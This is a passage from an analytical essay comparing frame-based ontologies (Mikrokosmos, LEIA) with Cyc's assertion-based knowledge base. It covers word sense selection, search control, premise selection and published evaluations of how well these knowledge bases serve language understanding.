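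If nobody had relaxed the constraint on the agent of *adquirir*, the program would have to compare CORPORATION with HUMAN. These are far apart in the hierarchy, but the frame for CORPORATION has slots for the company's founder, owner and head, so the path to HUMAN is short. That fits how people talk, since "Roche bought a company" is shorthand for what some people at Roche did. A path from CORPORATION to ABSTRACT-OBJECT would have to go all the way up to OBJECT and down another branch, unless some slot provided a shortcut.

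The method depends on the ontology having many links besides is-a, which is one reason Mahesh gives for having so many properties. For example, a mechanic should be closer to tools than other people are, and a hierarchy alone won't place it closer.

But a measure based only on links can go wrong, and adding links can make it worse. Mahesh, Nirenburg and Beale (1997), in *If You Have It, Flaunt It*, use the sentence "John prepared a cake with the range". Suppose the program has decided that "range" is a piece of kitchen equipment and must choose between OVEN and STOVE. The verb maps to PREPARE-FOOD, whose instrument can be any cooking equipment, so both fit equally well. The concept that would help is BAKE, a kind of PREPARE-FOOD whose theme is baked food and whose instrument is an oven, but the sentence doesn't mention it. A method that looks for short paths may never use BAKE, because an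 equally short path connects baked food to PREPARE-FOOD without going through BAKE.

Now suppose that someone has entered a MANUFACTURED-BY link from STOVE to HUMAN but has not yet entered the same link for OVEN. John is human, so STOVE is now closer to the other words in the sentence, and the program picks it even though the new link has nothing to do with cakes. The link is true and could be useful in a sentence about factories. Adding a direct link between OVEN and baked food would fix this sentence, but it would also make the program pick OVEN in "John ate the cake on the range", where nothing favours that reading.

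Mahesh and colleagues solved the problem by having the program use the contents of the frames as well as the links between them. After choosing a concept for a word, the program checks that concept's children against the other words. If exactly one child fits, it switches to that child and applies its constraints. Of the kinds of food preparation in the ontology, only BAKE has baked food as its theme, so the program interprets "prepared" as BAKE. BAKE requires an oven, which rules out STOVE. Having frames didn't by itself make reasoning easier here, because the program still needed a procedure to find knowledge that was already in the right frame.

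### From a sentence to its meaning

The sentence about Roche shows how the program chooses a concept. A second example, from McShane and colleagues' 2022 paper, shows what it builds once it has chosen. The sentence is "Yesterday Dr. Jones performed surgery on Mary Smith", and the program draws on the frame for SURGERY, a kind of MEDICAL-EVENT. These are some of its slots:

| Slot of SURGERY | default | sem | relaxable-to |
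|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | SURGEON | PHYSICIAN | HUMAN |
| BENEFICIARY | MEDICAL-PATIENT | ANIMAL | none |
| INSTRUMENT | none | SCALPEL, SCISSORS, FORCEPS and others | none |
| CAUSED-BY | none | MEDICAL-DISEASE, INJURY | none |

The 2005 version of this concept was stricter. Its agent was a surgeon, a constraint that could be relaxed only to a doctor, and its beneficiary was a medical patient.

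The lexicon has an entry for the whole construction "someone performs surgery on someone". The entry has two parts. The syntactic part lists what the program should find in the sentence, which is a subject, the words "perform surgery on" and an object. The semantic part tells the program to create an instance of SURGERY, with the meaning of the subject as its AGENT and the meaning of the object as its THEME. "Dr. Jones" and "Mary Smith" each give an instance of HUMAN with a name attached. The word "yesterday" calls a small procedure, which looks for the date of the statement and subtracts a day. The result is a text meaning representation:

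```
SURGERY-1
    AGENT               HUMAN-1
    THEME               HUMAN-2
    TIME                ((find-anchor-time) -1 DAY)
HUMAN-1
    HAS-TITLE           Dr.
    HAS-SURNAME         Jones
HUMAN-2
    HAS-PERSONAL-NAME   Mary
    HAS-SURNAME         Smith
```

The numbers mark instances, so SURGERY-1 is this particular operation. An agent that remembers this structure can connect it with later sentences about Jones or Smith, and it can look up SURGERY to infer what the sentence left out, such as that Smith probably had a disease or injury. Differently worded sentences with the same meaning should produce the same structure.

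So far, HUMAN-1 meets only the loosest constraint on the agent. The program has not inferred that Jones is a surgeon, since "Dr." is only a title and many people who hold it can't perform surgery. The program could reasonably guess from the default filler that Jones is a surgeon, but that would be a further step.

The patient is the BENEFICIARY in the frame but the THEME in the representation, because the lexicon entry uses THEME. The published frame is only an excerpt, so the full one may have a THEME slot too. If it doesn't, the constraint that the patient should be an animal would never apply to Mary Smith. Such mismatches are easy to introduce when different people write the lexicon and the ontology by hand, and Mahesh's team wrote a program to look for them.

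### Scriptlets

The frames so far describe one event at a time, and each slot is independent of the others. Many everyday expectations link two events that involve the same people. For example, if one person asks another a question, the second person usually answers the first. To record this, the ontology must refer to the same two people in both events.

Mahesh's team considered adding this ability in 1996, and its main example was a conversation, in which the speaker and listener keep switching roles. The team decided against it because it would have needed a new analyser, better editing tools and retraining for everyone who used the ontology, and translation seemed possible without it.

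The LEIA ontology now has such structures, and the group calls the small ones scriptlets. (It also has full scripts, which describe complex events at length. The group wrote some to simulate patients for training doctors.) McShane and colleagues illustrate scriptlets with the concept for asking a yes-no question, REQUEST-INFO-YN, and two of its ancestors. Each of the three has a slot called HAPPENS-NEXT:

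| Concept | Expected next (default) | Also normal (sem) |
|---|---|---|
| COMMUNICATIVE-ACT | The other person communicates something back | The other person does something else, or does nothing |
| REQUEST-INFO | The other person responds to the request | The other person does something else |
| REQUEST-INFO-YN | The other person responds in one of the ways usual for a yes-no question | The other person does something else |

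All three concepts have the same two participants, HUMAN-#1 and HUMAN-#2, and in each case HUMAN-#2 acts next. The default gets more specific at each level. The local entry at REQUEST-INFO also removes the option "does nothing", because listening to a remark in silence is normal, but doing nothing when someone asks you for information would be odd. The option stays out of REQUEST-INFO-YN as well.

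Suppose someone asks "Did you eat a cookie?" and the reply is "Yes." The program represents the question as a request for one missing value, which is how true it is that the hearer ate a cookie. It then looks up HAPPENS-NEXT and favors interpretations of the next input that fall under the expected response. This selects, from the lexicon's many senses of "yes", the one that answers a yes-no question. That sense sets the missing value to 1 and swaps speaker and hearer, so the reply means "I ate a cookie". The group plans a visual counterpart to the lexicon that links gestures to the same concepts, so a nod would work the same way. The scriptlet belongs in the ontology because questions can also be asked without words, for example by pointing at a muffin and raising your eyebrows to ask whether someone wants it.

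A scriptlet is enough for an agent that only listens. It contains the range of things that might happen next but no way to choose among them, so an agent that takes part in the conversation also needs full scripts, goals and plans.

Scriptlets are also useful outside conversation. The concept ACCELERATE can now include the fact that an object's velocity is greater afterwards than before. Previously the group had to put this comparison in the lexicon entry for each such word, and would have had to copy it into the lexicon of every other language.

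### What the design costs

People write these frames by hand. Nirenburg, Raskin and Onyshkevych report in *Apologiae Ontologiae*, a defence of the approach from the Mikrokosmos years, that over 30 people had worked on the ontology and its predecessors in about eight years. That is far less labour than Cyc took, partly because the group tries to add only what its working systems need. But it produced only a few thousand concepts, and some of the work went into repairs. The ontology the Mikrokosmos team started with had 300 concepts with no definition. In it, a fish dish had slots for luminance and age in years, both inherited from too high in the hierarchy. The team deleted about 500 entries before doubling the size of what was left. A quarter of a century later, Nirenburg, McShane and English (2020), in *Content-Centric Computational Cognitive Modeling*, still described acquiring knowledge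 as slow work with no immediate benefit, and gave this as the reason most builders of such systems avoid it.

The meanings are also coarse. In Mikrokosmos, WALK and RUN are separate concepts that differ only in name. The real difference is that a runner sometimes has both feet off the ground, and Mahesh judged that no translation would ever depend on it. "Suggest", "urge" and "order" share one concept, with an attribute for how forceful the speaker is. The 1996 ontology also left out the typical sizes of objects, because finding the right values would have taken a lot of work. A program would need those sizes to interpret Lenat's sentence "The box is in the pen".

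A slot relates one concept to one filler, so all relations are binary. Mahesh's example is a corporation that has a good reputation in one line of business and a poor one in another. Mikrokosmos can record that the corporation works in advertising and that it has a good reputation, but not that the good reputation is in advertising. The ontology also has no general way to express negation, "either... or" or "at least two", so it can't record that a merger takes at least two organisations. Scriptlets have narrowed some of these gaps because they can relate several participants and events, but in 2022 the basic entry was still a property, a facet and a value.

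Finally, the hierarchy doesn't obey the usual rules for a well-built taxonomy, and its builders said so. Mahesh goes through four principles from a 1995 paper by Bouaud and colleagues and explains how Mikrokosmos breaks each one:

- A child concept should share the whole meaning of its parent. But many animals are raw material for farm products, and the team had to block that slot for HUMAN.
- Something should distinguish a child from its parent. Nothing in the ontology distinguishes INVERTEBRATE from ANIMAL.
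- Something should distinguish siblings from each other. WALK and RUN break this rule.
- The children of a concept should all differ along a single dimension. LABORATORY, sitting next to the for-profit and non-profit organisations, does not.

Critics at the time objected that ontology building lacked principles, so two teams would never arrive at the same ontology. Nirenburg, Raskin and Onyshkevych agree that no such principles exist, but reply that the same is true of grammars and that many different ontologies could be equally good. For them, an ontology is bad if the systems built on it work badly. This is reasonable, but it makes the ontology hard to judge on its own, since a poor translation might equally be the fault of the lexicon or the parser.

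Most of these limits were deliberate. Mahesh lists limited expressiveness as a virtue and rejects the freedom to make arbitrary assertions within the ontology. The lexicographers who used it were experts in languages, not logic, and they needed to find a concept and see all of it in one place. If its meaning depended on assertions scattered around the ontology, they could only query the system and accept the results. Mahesh adds that saving computation was not the reason for keeping inheritance simple. In 1996, the main objection to something like a sea of assertions was that people couldn't read it, whereas the objection in the 2022 footnote is that it complicates reasoning by machines.

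## Does storing knowledge as separate assertions make reasoning harder?

McShane and colleagues don't explain how a sea of assertions would complicate machine reasoning. One way to find out is to break their frame for SURGERY into assertions and see what a program can no longer do.

### The SURGERY frame as assertions

The most literal translation turns each filler into a separate statement. In Mahesh's notation, part of the result is:

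```
slot(SURGERY, IS-A,        VALUE,        MEDICAL-EVENT)
slot(SURGERY, AGENT,       DEFAULT,      SURGEON)
slot(SURGERY, AGENT,       SEM,          PHYSICIAN)
slot(SURGERY, AGENT,       RELAXABLE-TO, HUMAN)
slot(SURGERY, BENEFICIARY, DEFAULT,      MEDICAL-PATIENT)
slot(SURGERY, BENEFICIARY, SEM,          ANIMAL)
```

A program can get the frame back by collecting every statement that starts with SURGERY, and with an index this takes about as long as opening a record. So this translation loses nothing, but it also gains nothing, because the statements still describe a record. A general reasoner can't use RELAXABLE-TO until someone writes down what follows from it.

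A translation closer to Cyc's style makes statements about surgeries themselves:

```
1. Every surgery is a medical event.
2. Whoever performs a surgery is a surgeon.           (true by default)
3. Whoever performs a surgery is a physician.         (true by default)
4. Whoever performs a surgery is human.
5. Whoever undergoes a surgery is a medical patient.  (true by default)
6. Whoever undergoes a surgery is an animal.
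```

Storing the knowledge as separate assertions preserves the three levels of constraint on the agent. If a program is told only that someone operated on Mary Smith, it concludes that a surgeon did. If it then learns that the person was a general practitioner, it withdraws assertion 2 and keeps assertion 3. If the person was a ship's cook, only assertion 4 remains. A sentence in which a committee performs the surgery contradicts assertion 4, so the program should look for another interpretation.

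To choose between SURGERY and MILITARY-OPERATION, the program would also need a rule to prefer the interpretation that overrides the fewest defaults. The frame-based program similarly needs an order in which to check the facets.

The second translation does lose the boundary of the frame. Suppose other people have entered that hospitals charge for surgery, that tonsillectomies are surgeries, and that a certain senator had surgery in March. These assertions mention surgery just as the first six do, and nothing separates the two groups. The frame author's choice of which facts to include is also knowledge. Cyc could store it, since a CycL assertion can be about another assertion, but someone would have to make that choice for each concept.

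### Rules that belong to no frame

Translating in the other direction is harder. Lenat's examples of common sense include the rule that two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a specialisation of the other. This rule covers every pair of professions, so it has no natural place in the record for any one profession.

The rule that separates biological groups has the same form. Simplified, and with some invented names, it looks like this in CycL:

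```
(implies
   (and (isa ?A BiologicalGroup)
        (isa ?B BiologicalGroup)
        (unknown (genls ?A ?B))
        (unknown (genls ?B ?A)))
   (disjointWith ?A ?B))
```

The two `unknown` conditions hold when Cyc can't find a chain of `genls` assertions from one group to the other. It finds no such chain between mice and moose, so it concludes that nothing is both. If someone then enters Jerry as a mouse, Cyc can infer that Jerry is not a moose.

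The rule makes millions of statements unnecessary by treating missing information as evidence, so it can lead to false conclusions. If Cyc's builders had forgotten to enter that whales are mammals, the rule would imply that no whale is a mammal.

The builders of a frame system could write a procedure that does the same job, but the rule would then be in the program, not the ontology. People browsing the ontology wouldn't see it, and programs that reason about rules couldn't access it.

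So breaking frames into assertions preserves every conclusion the frames supported and allows others. But a rule this general can be slow to use. To show that Jerry is not a moose, for example, a program has to find a group that contains Jerry and is disjoint from the moose. If it starts with the rule, it may check whether Jerry belongs to each of nearly 10,000 groups. If it starts with Jerry, it finds *mouse* at once and is almost finished. Both searches use the same knowledge and end in the same proof, and the logic doesn't specify which to try.

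### Birthday parties and photons

When someone asks Cyc a question, it mostly reasons backwards. It looks for rules whose conclusions match the question, replaces the question with the conditions of one of those rules, and repeats this until it reaches facts it already has. If ten rules match at every step, there are a million lines of reasoning to follow after six steps.

*Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) describes how Cyc's search can follow irrelevant rules. Cyc had 21.7 million assertions at the time, including nearly a million `genls` facts and about 99,000 rules that combine two relations to infer a third. Suppose someone asks what kinds of event happen as part of a birthday party. Under one of Cyc's rules, when something absorbs a photon, its excitation is part of that event. Since this rule is about parts of events,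 it matches the question, so Cyc would start checking whether a birthday party is a kind of photon absorption.

Cyc's type constraints don't prevent this, because the rule requires its first argument to be a kind of situation, and a birthday party is one.

A program that uses frames would never come across the photon rule. It would open the record for birthday parties, look for a slot listing the parts of the event, and move up to the parent concept if it found none. This example is probably the strongest support for the criticism. Cyc finds rules through the relations they mention, and a very general relation, such as one event being part of another, appears in rules from every subject. But the frame program avoids irrelevant rules by looking only at the records along one path, so it won't find an answer that depends on combining rules from several places.

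### Two levels and a thousand shortcuts

Cyc's builders try to separate what to store from how to reason with it quickly. People write assertions in CycL at what the builders call the epistemological level, without worrying about speed. The inference engine works at the heuristic level, where it can store the same knowledge in whatever form gives the fastest answers. The "sea of assertions" describes only the epistemological level.

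At the heuristic level, Cyc has many modules, small programs with their own data structures that each handle one common kind of question. Reed and Lenat counted over 500 of them in 2002. One of their examples is the question "Is George Bush tangible?" A general theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, would need nine steps to answer it, climbing the hierarchy from Bush one level at a time and applying an axiom at each. A module for the hierarchy follows the links directly, as a frame system does. It can also store the complete list of collections above each collection in advance, so that answering takes a single lookup.

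This matters for the criticism because a language program mostly uses its ontology to check whether one thing is a kind of another, such as whether a surgeon is a physician or whether a corporation is an abstract object. Cyc does these checks without searching its sea of assertions.

Other modules are more specialised. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* mentions one that balances chemical equations and puts the total number of modules at over 1,100. It also describes a general theorem prover as "hopelessly slow" and notes that logical reasoning used to be painfully slow with only a few hundred rules. Cycorp therefore more or less agrees that reasoning over a plain collection of assertions is impractical. It has built over a thousand modules to avoid doing so, and these add considerable complexity of their own.

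Microtheories also help, since Cyc can ignore contexts that the question doesn't draw on. Cycorp adds that when a line of reasoning reaches distant contexts and runs into a contradiction, Cyc stops pursuing it.

The modules don't cover everything, and Cyc still has to decide what to try first when many rules apply. *The Cyc System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004) reports that by 2004 Cyc had a component that learned from experience which paths tend to lead to answers. It also describes dozens of settings that users could adjust. If an answer took too long, a user could allow more time, and Cyc would continue from its stored intermediate results.

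Sharma and colleagues added two more ways of ordering the search. The first records which kinds of thing each rule has worked for. For example, one rule about location had succeeded with the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis and Angel Stadium in Anaheim. From 1,900 such successes, their program learned that the rule works for places on the map. If someone then asks what is inside a leaf cell, Cyc still has the rule but tries it late, because a cell is not a place on the map. They built 18,383 of these records. In effect, the records reattach rules to the kinds of thing they are about, as frames do from the start.

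The second method uses a statistical model to predict how promising a partial line of reasoning is. The model was fitted to 2.5 million points sampled from past searches, using features such as the depth of the search and the number of conditions left to satisfy. Cyc found an answer 94% of the time when one condition was left, but less than 1% of the time when two were left.

They tested both methods on 3,748 questions that Cycorp's engineers had written for earlier projects, with a limit of five minutes each. The baseline in this table is Cyc with its other heuristics still on:

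| Questions | Number | Answered, baseline | Answered, both methods | Hours, baseline | Hours, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% | 13.7 | 0.8 |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% | 55.0 | 4.0 |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% | 100.8 | 6.8 |

In the baseline run, with all those other heuristics on, Cyc failed to answer about three quarters of the common-sense questions in time, even after more than thirty years of work on it. But the questions were deliberately hard, because Sharma and colleagues left out any that Cyc could answer in a few milliseconds, such as whether Marvin Minsky is a person. The training data also came from Cyc's stock of stored questions, so the improvement might be smaller on questions of a new kind.

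Even with both methods, the questions took 8 to 14 seconds each on average. That is fine for an analyst preparing a report, but it would be slow for a conversational agent that had to reason this deeply about each remark.

### Choosing the premises first

A program can pick out a small set of assertions that seem relevant and search only those, instead of steering the search through the whole knowledge base. Theorem-proving researchers call this premise selection.

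About 90% of Cyc's ontology can be translated into first-order logic, the simpler logic that general theorem provers accept, so outsiders have been able to test their own programs on it. *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (Hoder and Voronkov, 2011) used test problems drawn from Cyc with over three million axioms each. Each problem has a proof that uses fewer than 20 of those axioms. Any modern prover would finish almost instantly if given only the axioms in the proof, so nearly all of the difficulty is in finding them.

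One way to find the axioms relevant to a question is to start with the question's terms, take every axiom that mentions one of them, add the new terms in those axioms, and repeat. An index makes this fast, but the search selects almost the whole knowledge base once it reaches a term such as "subclass", which occurs in a huge number of axioms.

Hoder's method, called SInE, lets a term bring in an axiom only if it is the rarest term in that axiom. Their example shows both how this works and how it fails:

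```
1. If X is a subclass of Y and Y is a subclass of Z,
   then X is a subclass of Z.
2. Petrol is a subclass of liquid.
3. Stone is not a subclass of liquid.
4. Beverage is a subclass of liquid.
5. Beer is a subclass of beverage.
6. Guinness is a subclass of beer.
7. Pilsner is a subclass of beer.
```

The question is whether beer is a subclass of liquid, and the proof needs axioms 1, 4 and 5. "Subclass" occurs in seven axioms, "beer" and "liquid" in three each, and "beverage" in two. The rarest term in each of axioms 4 and 5 is therefore "beverage", which isn't in the question, so the program selects only axiom 1 and can't find the proof.

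If someone deletes the axiom about pilsner, "beer" occurs in only two axioms, the same number as "beverage". It can then bring in axiom 5, which introduces "beverage". That term brings in axiom 4, and the proof succeeds. Adding the pilsner axiom therefore stops the system from working out that beer is a liquid. The Mikrokosmos team had a similar problem when a true fact about who makes stoves changed their program's conclusion about which appliance John baked a cake in. Both programs use the structure of the knowledge base to determine what is relevant, so adding an unrelated fact can change what they conclude.

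Hoder and Voronkov fix this case with a tolerance setting that lets a term bring in an axiom even if the term is slightly more common than the axiom's rarest term. They can also limit the number of rounds. On the largest Cyc problems at the strictest tolerance, one round selected 29 axioms on average, three rounds selected 505, and unlimited rounds selected about 36,000. At the loosest tolerance with no limit, the program selected over two million.

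They tested the method in Vampire, a leading theorem prover. With selection, Vampire solved 50 problems that had at least 1.28 million atoms (the simple statements that make up axioms). It solved none of these 50 without selection. Only the Cyc problems are that large. Selection can also prevent Vampire from solving a problem. Of the 721 problems with at least 10,000 atoms that Vampire solved, it could solve 243 only with selection and 64 only without it.

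Results in the annual competition for theorem provers were similar. Its division for large theories used problems from Cyc, from the rival ontology SUMO, and from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics. Hoder's program won in 2008, solving 88 of 150 problems. In 2009, the four entrants that used the method took the first four places and solved between 35 and 69 of the 100 problems, while the best of the others solved 18. By 2010, five of the seven entrants, including the winner, relied on it alone.

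Hoder and Voronkov found the mathematical problems much harder for the method than the Cyc problems. A question to Cyc is usually one short statement with few terms, whereas a mathematical problem may come with a long list of assumptions.

Most later work on premise selection has been for mathematics, and machine learning has largely replaced counting terms. *MagnusHammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, trained to retrieve premises. It retrieved better ones than hand-engineered symbolic methods did. Mathematicians use selectors like this inside tools called hammers, which choose premises, pass them to an external prover, and rebuild any proof it finds in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Neural selectors can now suggest premises from libraries outside their training data.

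A better selector should also help with a knowledge base like Cyc. But while a missed premise in mathematics can only cause the prover to miss a proof, with defaults it can cause a false conclusion. If the selector picks "every bird flies" and "every penguin is a bird" but overlooks "no penguin flies", the program will conclude that penguins fly. Cyc tries to guard against this by looking for all the arguments for and against a conclusion before accepting it, so its search can't stop at the first proof.

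Frames handle exceptions better, because a program that searches upward from PENGUIN finds the exception before the general rule that birds fly, and doesn't have to search for arguments against flying. This works less well when a concept has several parents with conflicting values, but in ordinary cases it is an advantage of storing knowledge in frames, separate from any difference in what the two forms can express.

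### Collecting what matters about one thing

An agent that looks up SURGERY isn't trying to prove anything. It wants the facts about surgery that bear on what someone just said.

*Dynamic Case Creation and Expansion for Analogical Reasoning* (Mostek, Forbus and Meverden, 2000) describes a program that compared historical situations and needed a set of relevant facts for each one. Mostek, Forbus and Meverden argue against storing these sets in advance. Facts about Great Britain belong in descriptions of the First World War, the Second World War and the country itself, so it is hard to decide what to store where. Relevance also depends on the task. Britain's livestock feeding practices have little to do with its military options but a lot to do with its economic relations with the rest of Europe.

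They propose keeping all facts in one general store and gathering a bundle when a task calls for it:

1. Pick the entity that the bundle is about.
2. Collect every fact that mentions the entity and uses a relation relevant to the task.
3. Drop facts that the task rules out. For example, someone asking what options a country had in a crisis should leave out what happened afterwards.
4. Do the same for the other things that the collected facts mention, but with a stricter filter.

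Without the stricter filter, the program would eventually collect the whole knowledge base, for the same reason that the simplest form of premise selection fails on "subclass".

The relations relevant to understanding sentences about surgery would include who performs it, who undergoes it, what instrument is used, and why it is done. Step 2 would then return something close to the SURGERY frame, if someone had entered the facts.

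Mostek and colleagues tested their program in a US defence research project where two competing teams built knowledge bases to answer analysts' questions about international crises. One team used Cyc, and the other was from the contractor SAIC. A typical question was which party in the Persian Gulf War most resembled Iran in an invented conflict. The full bundle for a single conflict contained up to 1,891 facts in Cyc's knowledge base and up to 2,062 in SAIC's.

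The program began with small bundles and added detail only where it needed to decide between rival matches. Mostek and colleagues report that this cut storage by 75% on average and made the comparisons 4.6 times faster. For one question on SAIC's data, their method took 27 seconds, while comparing the full bundles hadn't finished after 3,000. On small bundles, their method was a few seconds slower.

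These results are weaker evidence about Cyc than they look. For five of the six questions put to Cyc's knowledge base, the program ended up with every fact in the full bundles. The time it saved on the largest ones (141 seconds instead of 821 for the slowest question) came from comparing only parts that already seemed to correspond. The list of relevant relations excluded only internal bookkeeping, so the experiment hardly tested whether a program can pick out the facts that matter. It also used particular countries and conflicts rather than general concepts like surgery.

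Gathering facts with Mostek's method still takes human judgement, but someone decides which relations matter for each task, whereas the author of a frame decides what matters for each concept. This might take much less work for an agent that does a few tasks with thousands of concepts. The result would be cruder, though, because the program could use a list of relations to find that the typical surgical instruments are scalpels and forceps only if someone had already entered that fact.

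### Which part of the criticism holds

McShane and colleagues are wrong if they mean that a program can conclude less from separate assertions. They are right that such a store needs more machinery, as Cycorp's 1,100 modules show, but much of that machinery handles rules that McShane and colleagues' ontology can't hold. Assertions limited to what their frames can express would be easy to reason with, as the literal translation of SURGERY shows.

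The criticism is strongest about relevance. Asking Cyc for every kind of person returns more than 6,700 answers, whereas the author of a frame has already picked out a few facts and marked which are typical. Cyc could include the same judgements, so the criticism is more about what its builders chose to write down than how they stored it.

A direct test would need to express the same few thousand concepts in both forms and have a program interpret the same sentences using each. Nobody appears to have run one, and a fair one would be hard to design because each group's reasoning programs depend on its own notation. Morbini and Schubert (2009) had a smaller version of this problem in *Evaluation of EPILOG*, which tests a reasoner designed for natural language. No public test sets existed for the reasoner's unusual logical language, so they took their common-sense questions from the research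 edition of Cyc.

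## How well have these knowledge bases served language systems?

The evidence comes from a handful of small tests and from the builders' accounts of their own applications. It is hard to interpret because a program can misunderstand a sentence for several reasons. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, first asks whether Cyc contains the knowledge that an inference needs. If it does, Cyc may still fail because its inference methods are too weak, the search takes too long, or it ends up preferring a wrong answer. Missing knowledge is a failure of coverage, which can occur in any knowledge base, however it is organised. Slow searches and wrong preferences might be failures of organisation. A language program can also fail because it has the right concept but no lexicon entry leading to it from the English word.

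### Twenty everyday inferences

Cox (2005), in *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, looked at whether ResearchCyc, the version of Cyc that Cycorp licenses to researchers, could help a program decide if one short text implies another. Stanford University already had a system for this task, which got most of its background knowledge from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Cox picked 20 pairs of texts from a 2005 competition. In each pair, the first text implies the second, but the Stanford system had answered that it doesn't, and the missing step looked like a small piece of vocabulary or common sense.

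The team planned to parse both texts with Stanford's own tools because it couldn't get Cyc's parser to work in the early releases. ResearchCyc's lexicon would then supply a template for the main verb of each text. The template for one use of "feed", for example, creates a feeding event and makes the subject the giver, the object the thing given, and the indirect object the receiver. Finally, the system would search ResearchCyc for a path between the concepts from the two texts.

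These are seven of the 20 pairs, shortened to the part that matters:

| First text | Second text | What ResearchCyc had |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Braves pitcher | plays for the Braves | No baseball teams, and "pitcher" only as a container |
| wounded by a bullet he fired | he shot Reagan | A template for "shoot" only in the sense of taking a picture |
| Clinton appointed him director | he is the director | "Appoint" only for ambassadors |
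| won four Academy Awards | won four Oscars | Neither name |
| venue of the Ryder Cup | will host the Ryder Cup | Both relations, but no clear connection between them |
| holds the hostages | kidnapped the tourists | Both concepts, connected only as crimes |
| treat injured surfers | assist accident victims | Both concepts, two steps apart in the hierarchy |

Going by Cox's notes, the main obstacle in about 15 of the 20 pairs was a word or construction that ResearchCyc lacked or covered only in the wrong sense. In three more, it could interpret both texts but had no useful link between them. In the remaining two, it helped somewhat by placing "treat" near "assist" and connecting "EU" to the European Union. Cox concluded that ResearchCyc could almost never get from one sentence to the other by itself, and that gaps in the lexicon were the most serious problem.

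ResearchCyc's templates failed to support even the textbook inference from "John bought a car from Paul" to "Paul sold a car to John". The template for buying something *from* someone correctly gave a buying event, but the template for selling something *to* someone gave an event of offering goods for sale, which had no well-defined relationship to buying. The right template was under a different grammatical pattern for "sell", so a program would have found it only by trying both patterns.

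Most of these are failures of coverage, and breaking the knowledge into frames would not have helped. A baseball frame is no use to a program whose lexicon defines "pitcher" only as a jug. The missing links are less clear-cut. For "home of", as in "Milan is the home of the La Scala opera house", ResearchCyc offered a relation for residing in a dwelling. For "located in", it offered a relation for finding an object in a place, and the two had no obvious connection. Cyc's builders can always add relations, but someone has to remember to link each new relation to the existing ones it bears on.

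McShane and colleagues deliberately keep their ontology small, so two descriptions of a place are less likely to use relations that nobody has connected. This advantage comes from restraint in adding vocabulary, which a builder could also exercise when writing separate assertions.

The study also has limits. Cox chose pairs that a system using WordNet had already failed on, so the results show what Cyc could have added to that system, not how well Cyc would do on ordinary text. All 20 implications were genuine, so the study couldn't measure how often Cyc would find a connection where there was none. It tested version 1.0 of ResearchCyc, without Cyc's own language tools.

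### Choosing among a word's meanings

A year later, Cycorp's own staff reported a larger test, using TextLearner, a program they were building to acquire knowledge by reading. It had to choose the right concept for each ambiguous word in four Wikipedia articles, on Angola, backgammon, biology and Thomas Jefferson, which totaled 13,535 words.

Other Cyc programs already used selectional constraints much as Mikrokosmos did. Given "Gates founded Microsoft", they could reject the reading in which garden gates founded the company, because Cyc requires a founder to be an agent. TextLearner also considered how close a word's possible meanings were to those of other words in the text. If an article mentions teachers and principals, "coach" more likely refers to a person than to a class of travel, because Cyc groups all three among the occupations. TextLearner also considered whether a meaning contributes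 to an interpretation of the larger phrase. Cyc can interpret "worn book" only if "book" means a physical copy, since a literary work doesn't wear out.

The two clues can correct each other. In "Their albums broke many sales records", closeness to albums favours the musical sense of "records", but "sales records" makes sense only if the records are best-ever figures.

TextLearner had the right concept among its candidates for 72% of about 2,100 ambiguous words. In those cases it had three candidates on average and picked the right one 57% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. It therefore got about 40% of all the ambiguous words right. In about 600 of its roughly 1,250 errors, the right concept wasn't among the candidates. In the other 650 or so, it was, but TextLearner picked a different one.

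Chance is a weak baseline, since always picking a word's most common meaning usually does much better. Cycorp's staff didn't report how that method would have done, or how much each clue contributed. The clue about occupations relies on statements about whole groups of concepts, which the Mikrokosmos frames couldn't express, so a separate score for it would have shown whether Cyc's richer language improved the results.

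The wrong choices can't all be blamed on the sea of assertions either. Some may have come from missing facts about the candidates, and others from the weights TextLearner gave its clues. The coverage errors are easier to explain, because Cycorp's staff create the concepts that common-sense reasoning needs and don't try to provide one for every meaning of every word. A language system needs those meanings whether or not they matter for other reasoning.

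### What Cyc's applications show

Cycorp has commercial applications in which Cyc handles some language. According to Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a program for the Cleveland Clinic used a short dialogue to help medical researchers work out what they wanted to ask the hospital's databases. The average time from the first query to an acceptable answer fell from two weeks to between two and five minutes.

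One query asked for patients who had appendectomies "in 2016 and 2017", which literally means people who had their appendix removed twice. Cyc has a rule that a part removed from an object generally can't be removed again, so it could infer that "and" meant "or". This is a good example of how general knowledge can help a system interpret language, because the rule isn't about surgery and someone preparing an ontology for database queries probably wouldn't think of it. The clinic's program also used the rule about pinched conduits.

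Cycorp generalises from cases like this, saying that when it deploys an application, Cyc typically already has over 99% of the knowledge the application will need. It also says that when the application runs, over 95% of the knowledge behind an answer is typically years old, about ten years on average. If so, the effort spent on general knowledge was worthwhile. But the percentages don't measure how often the answers are right, and Cycorp doesn't explain how it counted. It is also hard to attribute the two weeks saved to the knowledge base. The old process ran through nurses, database staff and a good deal of email, so any program that let researchers query the databases directly would have saved much of that time.

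The same document calls full language understanding "the next frontier". Cycorp reports some successful applications in what it calls stylised language, and says that in client projects Cyc often works from the output of other companies' language software, which picks out names, topics and simple relationships. Lexicons and grammars make up about 2% of Cyc's content. That would be about half a million assertions in a knowledge base of 25 million, so the lexicon may have improved a lot since Cox's study.

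Outsiders can't easily check any of this, and Davis gives three reasons. First, Cyc has no particular task, as Google Translate has translation. Second, people wrote its assertions by hand, so nearly all of them are presumably true, and the usual method of counting errors in a sample would reveal little. It matters more how much of common sense is missing, but nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of common sense. Third, newcomers find Cyc hard to use and even harder to inspect, so a proper evaluation would need months of help from Cycorp.

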